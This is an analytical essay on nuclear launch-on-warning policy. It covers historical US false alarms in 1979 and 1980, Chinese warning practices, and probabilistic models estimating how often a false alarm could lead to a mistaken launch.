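Some Chinese experts have warned about the danger of false alarms. In 2021 a writer in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, cited false alarms from 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to automate nuclear retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, argued in 2024 that higher readiness among all the major powers would make false alarms more likely, which Richter and Tom read as an indirect criticism of China's posture. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, no official talks on the subject had followed, according to *La Nouvelle Tribune*.

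Richter and Tom doubt that China has a firm two-sensor rule, although it has built the infrared satellites and large radars it would need to adopt one. They find that Chinese military researchers mostly propose technical ways to filter out false signals and say little about political or procedural checks that might slow a response. They cite an analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on artificial intelligence, published in 2018, whose writers worried more about missing a real attack than about raising a false alarm. More recently, an official publication praised a Rocket Force research director for removing security measures that slowed command and control. Researchers also want software to combine data from different sensors into a single assessment, which could make it harder for an officer to check whether two independent systems had detected the same missile.

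This evidence is indirect. Engineers at research institutes do not set the rules for a nuclear launch, and China has obvious reasons to keep those rules out of its journals. The United States kept its own warning instruction secret for seven years, so the lack of an equivalent in Chinese publications is weak evidence that China has none. Richter and Tom acknowledge that outsiders cannot assess the Chinese rule with high confidence. They would be more confident that China has such a rule if Chinese sources described separate assessments for each type of sensor, or treated the fused verdict as advice that officers must check against the original data.

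## How can a short deadline turn a sensor error into a launch?

Critics of launch on warning usually fear a sequence of errors rather than a faulty sensor firing a missile by itself. A sensor or computer reports an attack that is not happening, and officers find the report convincing enough to take to the head of state. Nobody disproves it before the last moment at which a launch order could still save the silo missiles. The leader orders a launch, and nobody can call the missiles back. No false alarm has ever led to a launch, so the dispute is about how likely the whole sequence is, and whether a single fault or crisis could cause several of the steps.

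### Missed attacks and false alarms

Engineers and commanders have to decide how closely a signal must resemble a missile before the warning system reports it. A lower threshold makes them less likely to miss a real launch or learn of it too late, but it also produces more false reports caused by fires, sunlight and falling satellites.

Two senators who investigated a run of alarms called this balance "a continuing problem" in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). The American satellites identified launches by comparing infrared signals with those of earlier Soviet missiles, and other heat sources can look similar. In 1979 duty officers held 78 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. Even a correct detection of heat can be misinterpreted. *‘Launch On Warning’* (Schaefer, 1981) retells a case from 1975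 in which a burning gas pipeline dazzled an American satellite over Siberia, and the US military assumed that the Soviet Union had used a secret anti-satellite weapon.

The STRATCOM warning instruction, which accepts more false reports of short-range missiles to gain speed, also lets site commanders relax a safeguard against accidental reports. In peacetime, an operator in the regional warning system must take two separate actions to release a missile report, but in a crisis or war the site commander may reduce this to one, according to the text Hayes quotes. The rule does not apply to warning of an attack on North America, but it illustrates why a crisis is dangerous for any warning system. Safeguards against false reports take time, and commanders are most tempted to drop them when time is short.

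Two-sensor confirmation avoids the trade-off only if the two sensors' errors are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting a false attack on any given day. If the errors are independent, the chance that both do so on the same day is one in a million. Now suppose there is also a one in 10,000 daily chance of a common-cause error, a single fault that makes both reports appear at once. The total chance rises to about one in 10,000, roughly a hundred times higher, and better sensors would hardly reduce it. The fault might be in a computer that combines the reports, or in a test program that imitates both.

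### Why a confirmed alarm may still be false

A warning system that rarely makes mistakes can still produce alarms that are mostly mistaken, if real attacks are rarer still. The share of alarms that are false is

false share = false alarm rate ÷ (false alarm rate + real attack rate)

assuming that the system detects every real attack. The rates below are illustrative and are not estimates. "Confirmed" means that the alarm has passed the two-sensor check.

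| Illustrative case | Confirmed false alarms | Real surprise attacks | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | once in 20 years | once in 1,000 years | 50 of 51 |
| Crisis | once in 20 years | once in 20 years | half |
| Crisis that also produces more false alarms | once in 5 years | once in 20 years | 4 of 5 |

A thousand calm years would bring fifty false alarms and one real attack, so a president who believed every alarm would be wrong fifty times out of fifty-one. In a crisis, the same alarm is much more likely to be real. But a crisis may also make false alarms more common, because both sides move forces, hold exercises and lower their thresholds. The third row shows that four out of five alarms can then still be false.

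Launching at even odds that an attack is real would make sense only to someone who thought that starting a nuclear war by mistake was no worse than losing the silo missiles in a real attack. If starting a war by mistake is ten times as bad, a president should launch only when the chance that the attack is real exceeds ten in eleven, or about 91 percent.

Defenders of launch on warning can accept this arithmetic but dispute the numbers used in it. If confirmed false alarms came only once in 10,000 years, then at the crisis rate 500 of every 501 alarms would be real. A president would also know more than that an alarm had occurred. Hundreds of missiles tracked for ten minutes by several sensors are much harder to dismiss as an error than a handful on one screen. The argument therefore depends heavily on how often a false alarm could pass the checks, and the illustration cannot be used to estimate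 that.

Sensors can also correctly detect a missile that is not part of an attack. Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of MIT point out in War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* that no warning sensor can show whether a warhead is armed. Russia has flight-tested unarmed missiles from Dombarovsky, where it also bases some of its silo missiles, so a missile launched from there by accident might be unarmed. Two-sensor confirmation would not help, because both sensors would detect a real missile. However, a single accidental launch would put little use-or-lose pressure on an American president.

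### What the deadline adds

Without a deadline, a false alarm ends by itself, because no warheads arrive. A president willing to wait half an hour would learn whether an ICBM attack was real without having to judge any sensor. Launch on warning requires a decision before then. In Blair's timeline, the president has to give the order by minute 17, so a false alarm that lasts until then could lead to a launch unless officers' checks expose it in time.

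The deadline also makes waiting risky. If the attack is real, each minute spent checking leaves less time to launch the missiles before they are destroyed in their silos. Bombers mostly escape this use-or-lose pressure because a crew can start its engines on a doubtful warning and shut them down when the doubt is resolved. A missile crew has no comparable intermediate step, since the only way to protect a missile in a silo from the incoming warhead is to fire it.

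Montoya and Kemp argue that the United States would retaliate against a genuine attack whether it launched early or late, so the option to launch under attack makes a launch more likely only when the alarm is false. This follows if enough weapons survive and someone with authority can still order their use. If an attack might kill the president or cut communications, the option also makes a launch more likely in a real attack, which is the case its defenders have in mind.

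An alarm on 3 October 1979 gives some idea of how a short deadline feels. At four in the morning the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant. Odom's memo *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) reported that one of three radars on the West Coast had detected a submarine-launched missile "with high confidence" and predicted that it would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Under the rules, the duty officer should have called a more urgent conference that included Brzezinski, the defense secretary and General Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the officers considered doing so. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the notice that accompanied the memo's release, Odom told Brzezinski that the experience made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

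The radar had detected a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit, and its computer had mistaken the object's path for a missile's. Nobody had a reason to launch over a single apparent missile heading for the sea. But if it had seemed to be aimed at Washington, there would have been little time to check.

### November 1979

Five weeks later, on 9 November, an error occurred in the system behind the sensors. A simulated Soviet attack, part of a test, appeared on NORAD's live warning display. Defense Secretary Brown described the incident to President Carter in a memorandum released as *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). NORAD's computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The operators at NORAD could not tell at once that it was false, so they began alerting others and checking.

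Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the data they received directly from some of the sensors did not match the data from NORAD. At about the same time, inconsistencies began to emerge at NORAD too. Its display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars had detected none and the warning satellites had reported no launches, though both were working. The Pentagon meanwhile called a threat assessment conference, and less than six minutes after the first alarm, its participants had concluded that the warning was false.

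By then or soon afterwards, ten fighters had taken off. So had the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though neither the president nor the defense secretary was aboard. Brown admitted that these aircraft launches needed correcting. He also told Carter that commanders had not put any nuclear forces on higher alert.

Later accounts contradict Brown on that point. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Schaefer describes a low-level alert at the ICBM bases, in which crews took launch keys and verification codes out of their strongboxes and put the keys in their slots. Brown wrote within two weeks and could draw on the commands' own reports, but he was also trying to reassure the president and suggested points to make to Congress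 and the press. He may not have counted the missile crews' step as an increased alert. The published claim that American bombers and missiles went on "full alert" is harder to reconcile with his memorandum.

Declassified records that William Burr assembled in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) suggest that staff were running attack-simulation software to test the NORAD computers when the simulation crossed into the regular warning display, for reasons nobody established. Newspapers instead blamed a technician who had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure. Officials had earlier refused NORAD's request for a separate testing computer because of a lack of money. Brown told Carter that he had eliminated the possibility of a repetition by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer without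 warning and coordination, but this addressed only one route into the system.

### June 1980

A different fault appeared seven months later. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message to confirm that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failed integrated circuit began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random, so different command posts received different numbers. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what they were sending.

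At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC officers called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Shortly after the first report, the duty controller sent the alert bomber crews to their aircraft and told them to start their engines. The display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board.

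Shortly afterward the display in Nebraska showed Soviet ICBMs, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine missiles. The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference while all four command posts looked for the source of the data. By this time everyone was convinced that the data were false. The duty officer still called the higher-level threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure all the participants knew there was no threat.

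Under the standard procedure, that conference led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff. NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no attack, but the aircraft still took off. It stayed in the air for several hours, according to a command history that the National Security Archive obtained. The harm was slight, but the episode shows that an automatic precaution can continue after the reason for it has gone.

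NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and on the afternoon of 6 June the false data came back. Odom reported in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) that some bomber crews had started their engines again, although officers had settled the matter without a threat assessment conference. The senators' report treats this as a successful reproduction of the error. But Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Investigators had therefore found a very likely cause but had not proved it.

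Hart and Goldwater write that officers disbelieved the screens on 3 June because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. Montoya and Kemp cite the 1979 and 1980 alarms as evidence that a fault can imitate confirmation by several sensors. A fault could do this, but neither of these did so for officers who looked at the sensors' own data.

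The system's wiring explains why. The satellites and the coastal radars that watched for submarine missiles sent their data straight to all four command posts. The large northern radars, which would confirm an ICBM attack, sent theirs only to NORAD, which passed on the results. Officers in Nebraska or at the Pentagon could therefore check a NORAD warning against the satellites, but for radar confirmation of an ICBM attack they depended on the same NORAD computers that had just given them a false warning. If a fault had also corrupted the satellite data, they would have had little except the telephone to check the warning.

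NORAD's repairs dealt with much of this. It changed the routine message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, added a display of what it was sending, and installed checks that compared outgoing messages with the original data. Strategic Air Command also changed its orders. Before June 1980, its duty officer alerted the bombers on any indication of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare the sensors' data with NORAD's. As a result, the bombers would start their engines on fewer false warnings, but would also start them a little later if an attack was real.

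### Which alarm woke Brzezinski?

The best-known story about these alarms does not exactly match any of them. Robert Gates, who had worked on the National Security Council staff, recounted it in his memoirs as Brzezinski had told it to him. Odom telephoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked for confirmation, and Odom called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was one minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to report that other warning systems showed no launches. In Gates's version, somebody had put exercise tapes into the computer.

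The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dated this call to 9 November 1979. Its 2001 collection (National Security Archive, 2001) had dated the call to 1980 but gave an exercise tape as the cause, which fits 1979. Kimball (2019) revised *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* in March 2020 to take account of newly declassified documents. The article now dates the call to 3 June 1980 but still gives the 1979 simulation as the cause.

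The declassified records best fit June 1980. The false data reached Nebraska at 2:26 that morning, shortly before the hour Brzezinski remembered. Odom wrote of the Pentagon's conference call on that date, "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie", which the National Security Archive quotes at the head of its newer collection. The faulty chip would have produced a number made up only of twos and zeros, which fits the figure of 2,200 but not 250. The October 1979 alarm also came before dawn, but it involved a single missile. Brzezinski or Gates most likely combined the June telephone calls with the November cause, but this is an inference, because Gates was repeating Brzezinski's memory.

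The date of the call affects how close the danger seems. If it came in June, Brzezinski was preparing to wake the president over an alarm that officers at the command posts had rejected within minutes. In that case, the weak point was communication between the officers and the White House, which better sensors would not have fixed.

### Did the checks work?

Brown thought that the November alarm had vindicated the warning system. He told Carter that its design lets human judgment override the computers' mistakes, and that "the system corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". Hart and Goldwater reached a similar conclusion about June, writing that the United States had "in no way" been close to unleashing nuclear war and that starting the bombers' engines was prudent and led to nothing irrevocable. Both alarms ended well before anyone had to call the missile attack conference,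 and officers had recognised the anomalies long before a president would have to decide whether to launch the ICBMs in Blair's timeline.

This is strong evidence that the checks can stop a crude error. In both cases the satellites and radars were working and had detected nothing, and experienced officers could see that within minutes. David Wright, a physicist who criticised the alert posture for the Union of Concerned Scientists, says that fairly calm relations with Moscow in November 1979 encouraged scepticism. But calm may not have been essential, because officers also rejected the data quickly in June, when relations were much worse after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

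The comparison is less reassuring for a submarine attack. The formal assessment in November took almost six minutes, which would be half of the missiles' flight time in Marsh's example of such an attack. In June, the apparent launch of submarine missiles was enough to send crews to their aircraft at once, because there was no time to wait.

Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argued that officials drew too much comfort from these outcomes. He thought that blaming a cheap chip or a misplaced tape let them avoid asking why the design had allowed such small faults to spread so far. He also asked what would have happened if real Soviet missile tests had coincided with the false data. Brown became less confident after the June alarms. He told Carter that he considered the situation "to be very serious" and that another, unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert. He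 still saw "no chance" of an irretrievable action, because people would be reading the data.

Senators Hart and Goldwater also raised a problem that critics of launch on warning mention less often. There was "an air of confusion" after the officers had dismissed the June data, and the senators wondered whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of false data. Officers who learn that the screens are often wrong may be slower to believe them when they are right. The threshold problem therefore applies to the officers too, because no procedure can make them both quicker to believe a warning and quicker to doubt it.

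### When precautions look like preparation

Critics worry most about an error that spreads from one country to another as their warning systems react to each other. A false alarm leads one side to start its bombers, launch its command aircraft and ready its missile crews. These are sensible ways to protect forces, but a state about to attack would take many of the same steps. If the other side detects them and raises its own readiness, the first side's sensors and intelligence officers will pick up real activity. The first side may then mistake this response to its own actions for independent confirmation of the alarm.

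American forces reacted in just this way to a Soviet exercise in March 1980. Soviet submarines fired training missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and the computers first estimated that one might land in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the bomber command changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m., two minutes before the conference convened, and that the president's airborne command post began to roll as the conference started. Five minutes later the officers established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom thought the procedures had worked well, and they had, but a routine Soviet launch had briefly changed the readiness of American nuclear forces.

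It is unclear whether the Soviet Union noticed such changes. On 14 November 1979, five days after the NORAD simulation, Leonid Brezhnev sent Carter a message calling the false alert "fraught with a tremendous danger". Soviet officials could have read about it in American newspapers, and the published records do not show whether Soviet intelligence had detected it at the time. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the message as the "opening shot in a propaganda campaign". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought Washington could hardly blame Moscow for worrying. He told his superiors that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. The American reply, which reached the Soviet embassy in December, called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

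After the June alarms, reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers who saw an American alert on their own systems might start a chain reaction. One official would give no assurance, and said he hoped the Soviet Union had the same safeguards as the United States. None of the declassified American records of 1979 and 1980 cited here shows Soviet forces raising their readiness in response, so a full chain reaction remains a hypothesis. There is stronger evidence for its separate parts. American forces took precautions in response to false data and reacted to routine Soviet launches, and Russian commanders reacted to a Norwegian research rocket in 1995.

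## How often would a false alarm outlast the decision time?

Officers rejected the false warnings of November 1979 and June 1980 within minutes, well before a president would have had to act on them. Under launch on warning, a false alarm becomes dangerous when officers need longer to disprove it than the leader has to decide. Several analysts have estimated how often that would happen, with results ranging from less than once in 19,000 years to an even chance during a single long crisis. The results differ mainly because the analysts counted different events as alarms and disagreed about whether a leader would act on a warning from only one kind of sensor.

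### Two clocks

The simplest model compares the time officers take to prove a warning false with the decision time. Both start when the warning looks serious enough to put to a leader. The alarm is dangerous if the decision time runs out first.

Analysts usually assume that alarms arrive at random around a steady average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. They also assume that the time officers need to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution, in which most alarms end quickly and a few drag on. Under these assumptions,

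unresolved alarms per year = alarms per year × e^(−decision time ÷ mean resolution time)

where e is about 2.718. Suppose there are 100 alarms a year and officers take two minutes on average to resolve one. If the leader has ten minutes, 100 × e^(−5), or about 0.7 alarms a year, will outlast the decision time. If the leader has five minutes, the number is 100 × e^(−2.5), or about 8. Halving the time multiplies the dangerous alarms by twelve. The table repeats the calculation for slower and faster officers, still with 100 alarms a year.

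| Mean time to resolve an alarm | Unresolved after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.7 a year | 0.005 | 0.00003 |
| 2 minutes | 8 | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| 3.5 minutes | 24 | 6 | 1.4 |
| 6 minutes | 43 | 19 | 8 |

An unresolved alarm leads to a launch only if officers take it to the leader and the leader orders one. Multiplying the figures in the table by the chances of those two steps gives the expected rate of mistaken launches.

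The exponential assumption makes the arithmetic easy, but it implies that an alarm that has already lasted eight minutes is exactly as likely to end in the next minute as a new one. In practice, officers probably dismiss the easy alarms early, and the ones that remain are hard. Suppose that 95 of the 100 alarms take two minutes on average and the other five take ten. The number still unresolved after ten minutes rises from 0.7 a year to about 2.5, and the five slower alarms account for three quarters of it. The danger therefore depends mostly on how long the worst alarms last, but the American figures that analysts have relied on are counts of conferences and don't include durations.

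### What the conference counts measure

Marsh obtained those figures, which cover 1977 to 1983, from NORAD for her 1985 thesis. They divide missile display conferences, the first step in assessing a warning, into routine conferences and those that officers called to evaluate a possible threat. The last column gives the number of threat assessment conferences, which brought in senior commanders.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
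|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

The number of routine conferences is a poor measure of false alarms. According to Hart and Goldwater, the routine conferences of 1979 and early 1980 all followed either a sensor detecting a real physical event or a change in a sensor's position or settings. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* reports that the Pentagon opened a display conference whenever the sensors detected a missile launch, and NORAD then told the participants whether the launch threatened North America. Many of the thousands of routine conferences therefore followed correct detections of foreign launches that threatened nobody.

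The 999 conferences on possible threats are closer to the data required for the models, but their number also depended on the rules for calling one. That number rose almost sixfold in six years. Marsh attributes the rise to more Soviet missile tests, more sensitive sensors that operators had to test and calibrate, and a change by the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the criteria for these conferences. A higher count could therefore mean that officers were checking more carefully.

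Faults in computers and communications, such as the failed chip of June 1980, are even harder to count. NORAD's spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that equipment might send false information two or three times a year, but NORAD had kept no record of such incidents before then.

Critics of launch on warning often quote a much larger number. In 1986 the Center for Defense Information, a research group in Washington, reported 20,784 false indications of missile attack on the United States between 1977 and 1984, of which more than 5 percent needed a second look. This total is almost certainly a count of NORAD's routine conferences, and it includes many events that the sensors reported correctly. NORAD counted 17,796 routine conferences up to 1983, which leaves 2,988 for 1984, an ordinary total for those years. Conferences on possible threats also come to 5.6 percent of the routine ones, which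 fits the "more than 5 percent" in the 1986 report.

### One sensor or two

Marsh used the smallest numbers in the table. An earlier model by Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey had treated every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and assumed that retaliation would follow automatically if officers took too long to resolve it. She objected that people evaluate the data at every stage and that no computer can order a launch. She counted only threat assessment conferences, of which there had been six, and took the rate as one a year. (She divided by six years, although her table covers seven.)

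Under one-sensor launch on warning, a president would be willing to launch on a low-confidence report from one family of sensors. The average wait before a mistaken launch could then be as short as one year. Marsh calls this a lower bound, because the alarm would also have to last long enough to persuade the president without a second sensor agreeing. She concludes more firmly that, about once a year, a president following this policy would have to decide whether to launch.

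Under two-sensor launch, a mistaken launch requires two overlapping false alarms. A launch order takes at least three minutes to carry out, so in a thirty-minute ICBM attack the second alarm must begin within 27 minutes of the first. If alarms arrive at random once a year on average, the chance that the next one arrives within 27 minutes is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.00005. Marsh converts this into an average wait of about 19,467 years. For a submarine attack, with a window of nine minutes, the same method gives 58,400 years. She considers both figures too low because she counted any two alarms, even two from the same kind of sensor, and ignored the requirement that the two sensors agree on where the missiles came from and where they would land.

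Six conferences are far too few to justify waits this precise. The waits are also very sensitive to what counts as an alarm, because in this method the number of overlapping pairs grows with the square of the alarm rate. If each of the 255 conferences on possible threats in 1983 had been an alarm that lasted the full half-hour, the method would give about three overlapping pairs a year. That is far too many, since nearly all those conferences must have ended much sooner, but it shows how much the result depends on the choice of column.

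Marsh also assumes that the two alarms are independent, so she leaves out common-cause errors. If a single fault imitated both sensors once in 200 years, the average wait would fall from 19,467 years to 198. Her thesis gives good reason to think that requiring two sensors is much safer than acting on one, but it doesn't establish that accidental war under the two-sensor rule would take many thousands of years on average.

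She also oversimplifies the alarms. She writes that in each case the sensor sites' own displays showed no sign of a launch. But Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences for 1979 and 1980, and two of them, in October 1979 and March 1980, began when sensors detected real objects.

### An even chance in a long crisis

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) reached a much more alarming result from NORAD's data. In their model of the warning and launch sequence, leaders had almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless their state adopted launch on warning. They thought both superpowers expected to be forced into that policy in a serious crisis. If so, they concluded, there would be about a 50 percent chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during a lengthy crisis.

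The result assumes that a long crisis has begun and that both sides are prepared to launch on warning. It is the chance of an alarm that could trigger an attack, though a leader could still refuse to launch.

A rough calculation shows how a figure of this size can arise. At the 1983 rate, a thirty-day crisis would include about 21 conferences on possible threats. If one in thirty of them outlasted the decision time, the expected number of dangerous alarms would be 0.7, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−0.7), or about 50 percent. At Marsh's rate of one alarm a year, the chance of any alarm in those thirty days would be only 8 percent. Marsh was also writing about peacetime, so the two studies contradict each other less than their headline results suggest.

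### A fault tree with two versions of calm

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) combined both kinds of alarm in one model and added factors that earlier studies had left out, including the chance of a crisis and the chance that a leader orders a launch. The model uses a fault tree, a type of diagram from the study of nuclear power plant accidents that starts with the accident and works back to the failures that could cause it. The calculation multiplies the probabilities of failures that must occur together and adds the rates of failures that would each be enough alone.

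In calm times, a false alarm leads to a launch in their tree only if it is serious enough for a threat assessment conference, officers raise it to a missile attack conference, and the leader orders a launch. In a crisis, a lesser alarm can also start the sequence if officers have not resolved it when the decision time runs out. This extra route is the two-clock model.

The reason for adding it is Blair's account of how NORAD judged its confidence. In effect, he wrote, NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two of them justified a high-confidence warning. In a severe crisis, intelligence reports could supply one of those signs and a false alarm from a single sensor could supply the other. NORAD also feared that saboteurs might disable a sensor, and in a crisis it was prepared to treat an unexplained failure as a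 sign of attack. Barrett and colleagues cite broadly similar evidence about Russia, where a crisis might allow a warning based on radar alone, although the criteria for identifying a target might then be stricter. If these accounts are right, a two-sensor rule could become a one-sensor rule in a crisis, the situation that worries critics most.

Their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) gives the numbers they used in the tree. The average time officers take to resolve an alarm is between one and six minutes, most likely 3.5. For an apparent ICBM attack in a crisis, an American president has between 15 and 25.5 minutes to decide and a Russian president between 9 and 23. For a submarine attack, the American has at most 5.5 minutes and the Russian at most one. The probability of a crisis in a given year is between zero and 6 percent, most likely 2 percent, which corresponds to one Cuban missile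 crisis in fifty years. A crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days. A computer drew 10,000 combinations of values from these ranges and calculated the yearly probability that either country would launch because of a false alarm.

They ran the model for two cases. In the first, "Danger Calm", a leader might believe a false alarm and launch even when relations were good. In the second, "Safe Calm", this could happen only in a crisis.

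| Yearly probability of a mistaken launch | Danger Calm | Safe Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Range containing 90 percent of results | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
| Median if one country moves its submarines back | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Median if both do | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Median if one country lowers its alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Median if both do | 0.5% | 0.1% |

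The range matters more than the mean or median. Its upper end is 350 times its lower end in Danger Calm and 5,000 times in Safe Calm. Barrett and colleagues ask readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values.

With these inputs, the two countries would spend an average of about fourteen hours a year in crisis, yet those hours produce about half of the mean risk in Danger Calm. An hour of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm. The other half of the risk comes from calm periods, which make up nearly all of the year. That half would disappear if leaders never believed a warning that arrived outside a crisis.

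The analysis also included nuclear terrorism, because an explosion or a stolen missile could resemble an attack by the other country, but this added little. In Danger Calm, ordinary false alarms reached the leader at a median rate of 0.01 a year, compared with 0.0006 for terrorist attacks.

### Submarines and alert levels

Moving missile submarines away from the other country's coast reduces the risk by giving its leader more time to find out that an alarm is false. In an apparent ICBM attack, a Russian leader would most likely have sixteen minutes to decide, and at the most likely resolution time, only about 1 percent of alarms would last longer than that. If the warning concerned a submarine close to Russia, the leader would have almost no time, and practically every alarm would outlast it. Moving the submarines back gives their missiles the flight time of an ICBM. In the model, this cuts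 the risk by two thirds in Danger Calm and nine tenths in Safe Calm, with no change in the number of alarms or how quickly officers resolve them.

This assumes that each side believes the other's submarines have moved. An officer who saw a false launch near the coast during a crisis would have to trust that no submarine could be there, even though submarines are hard to find. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that states would need a way to verify the submarines' positions, and that one side might exploit the other's trust to launch a surprise attack.

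The estimates for lowered alert are less informative because they follow almost entirely from the assumption that a false alarm during a period of lowered alert could not lead to a launch. Under that assumption, the risk must fall by about half if both countries spend half their time at lowered alert, and by about a quarter if only one does. The model also covers only mistaken launches, so neither set of estimates can be used to judge whether the changes would make a deliberate attack more likely.

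### What the numbers rest on

The alarm data are American and cover 1977 to 1983. When Barrett and colleagues wrote, NORAD had published no alarm rates since the mid-1980s, so they assumed that the earlier rates had not changed substantially and that Soviet and Russian warning systems worked much like the American ones. There is no comparable series for the Soviet Union or Russia. Podvig (2025) surveys Soviet and Russian incidents and examines the false alarm of September 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of January 1995 as the two most prominent warning events, but an annual rate cannot be estimated from two well-known cases.

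Better data on alarms would not remove the uncertainty, because the model's least certain input may be the probability that a leader responds to a false alarm by launching. Barrett and colleagues know of only one leader who explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response to a false alarm, Boris Yeltsin in 1995. Because no leader has ever launched in response to one, they used a standard method for estimating the probability of unprecedented events. It starts by treating every probability from zero to one as equally likely, then adjusts for each occasion when a leader could have launched and did not. One such occasion lowers the average from one half to one third. The model therefore assumes that a leader who receives a serious false alarm in calm times launches, on average, one time in three. For a crisis they counted no relevant cases, so the average stays at one half.

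Most people who have studied leaders would probably think these figures too high, and the answer depends heavily on them. If a leader would instead launch on one serious false alarm in a hundred, in calm or crisis, and everything else stayed the same, the mean yearly risk in Danger Calm would fall from 2 percent to about 0.05 percent, or from once in fifty years to once in two thousand. Alarm statistics cannot show which figure is closer to the truth.

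The model uses the same method to estimate the chance that officers raise a threat assessment conference to a missile attack conference. Each past conference that they did not raise lowers the estimate, so with fewer past conferences the estimated chance is higher. Cutting the number of false alarms therefore reduces the calculated risk by less than one would expect. Officers with less practice might be easier to mislead, but the effect in the model comes from having fewer conferences to base the estimate on.

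All these models also treat false alarms as independent of each other and of surrounding events. Barrett's later RAND paper, *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, describes a hypothetical case in which that assumption would fail. Falling oil revenue leaves Russia with a failing radar and only one satellite able to see the northern American missile fields. The satellite detects flares, which could be a gas fire or sunlight on clouds, and then debris destroys it. Officers have one ambiguous signal, no second satellite to check it and a sudden loss of contact that looks like sabotage. The two faults coincide by chance, but the shortage of money makes each more likely and removes the means of checking. Deliberate deception or a crisis could also link failures. Barrett adds that a conventional warhead on a converted ballistic missile would look like a nuclear attack to both satellites and radar.

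Barrett and colleagues also think they probably overestimated the chance of a crisis, because their figure comes mostly from the Cold War. But they suspect that the total may be too low, because the tree leaves out many ways the system could fail. They do not say which error is larger.

### What the absence of war can show

A long record without a mistaken launch rules out some estimates. If the yearly probability had been 8 percent or more, the chance of getting from 1975 to 2012 without a mistaken launch would have been less than 5 percent. Barrett and colleagues use this limit to check their model, which passes, though they admit that many readers will find 8 percent far too high to be a useful limit. Extending the period to fifty years lowers the limit to about 6 percent. At 2 percent a year, fifty years without a mistaken launch would still happen more than a third of the time. The record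 is therefore consistent with their mean estimate and with a risk a thousand times smaller.

Other estimates look close to theirs. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, recommends the same engineering approach, which breaks a catastrophe that has never happened into steps that have, but warns that it is significantly difficult to apply to deterrence. He had earlier estimated the risk of deterrence failing at around 1 percent a year. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, used Bayesian statistics to estimate that the probability of nuclear war over sixty-six years had been more than 50 percent, which works out at about 1 percent a year if the risk was steady.

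The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both of those figures cover every route to nuclear war, including crises and conventional wars that escalate, while the 2013 model covers only false alarms. If all three were right, false alarms would account for nearly the whole risk, a claim that appears in none of the three studies. The 2013 model also uses Hellman's crisis probability, so those two estimates are not independent.

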